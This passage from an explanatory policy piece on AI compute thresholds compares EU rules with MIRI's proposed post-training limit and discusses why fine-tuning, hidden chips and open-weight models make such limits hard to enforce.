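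Compute thresholds can include the later stages. The EU, for example, counts computation used for fine-tuning and for generating training data before a model's release. Changes that people make to someone else's model are harder to cover. Under the Commission's guidelines, these people generally become responsible for a new model only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original was trained with 10^25 operations, they could use more than 3 × 10^24 operations for additional training and stay below that threshold. This is over 30 times MIRI's limit for post-training.

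MIRI's lower limit is hard to enforce for the opposite reason. The 10,000 hidden chips in the earlier example would pass 10^23 operations in seven hours, and even sixteen chips, too few to need registering, would do so in six months. The limit also wouldn't apply to someone who improves a model only by writing better prompts or connecting it to new tools, because that involves no training.

A government that starts with a finished model can therefore skip most of the 290 days. Uranium enriched to 20% gives a similar head start, so the IAEA counts it more strictly. An AI agency could try to treat strong finished models the same way, by registering them and controlling who can modify them. It could do this only for models that stay on a few companies' computers and are not stolen. Anyone may already have a copy of an open-weight model, and no inspector can find out how many copies exist or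 what their owners have added.
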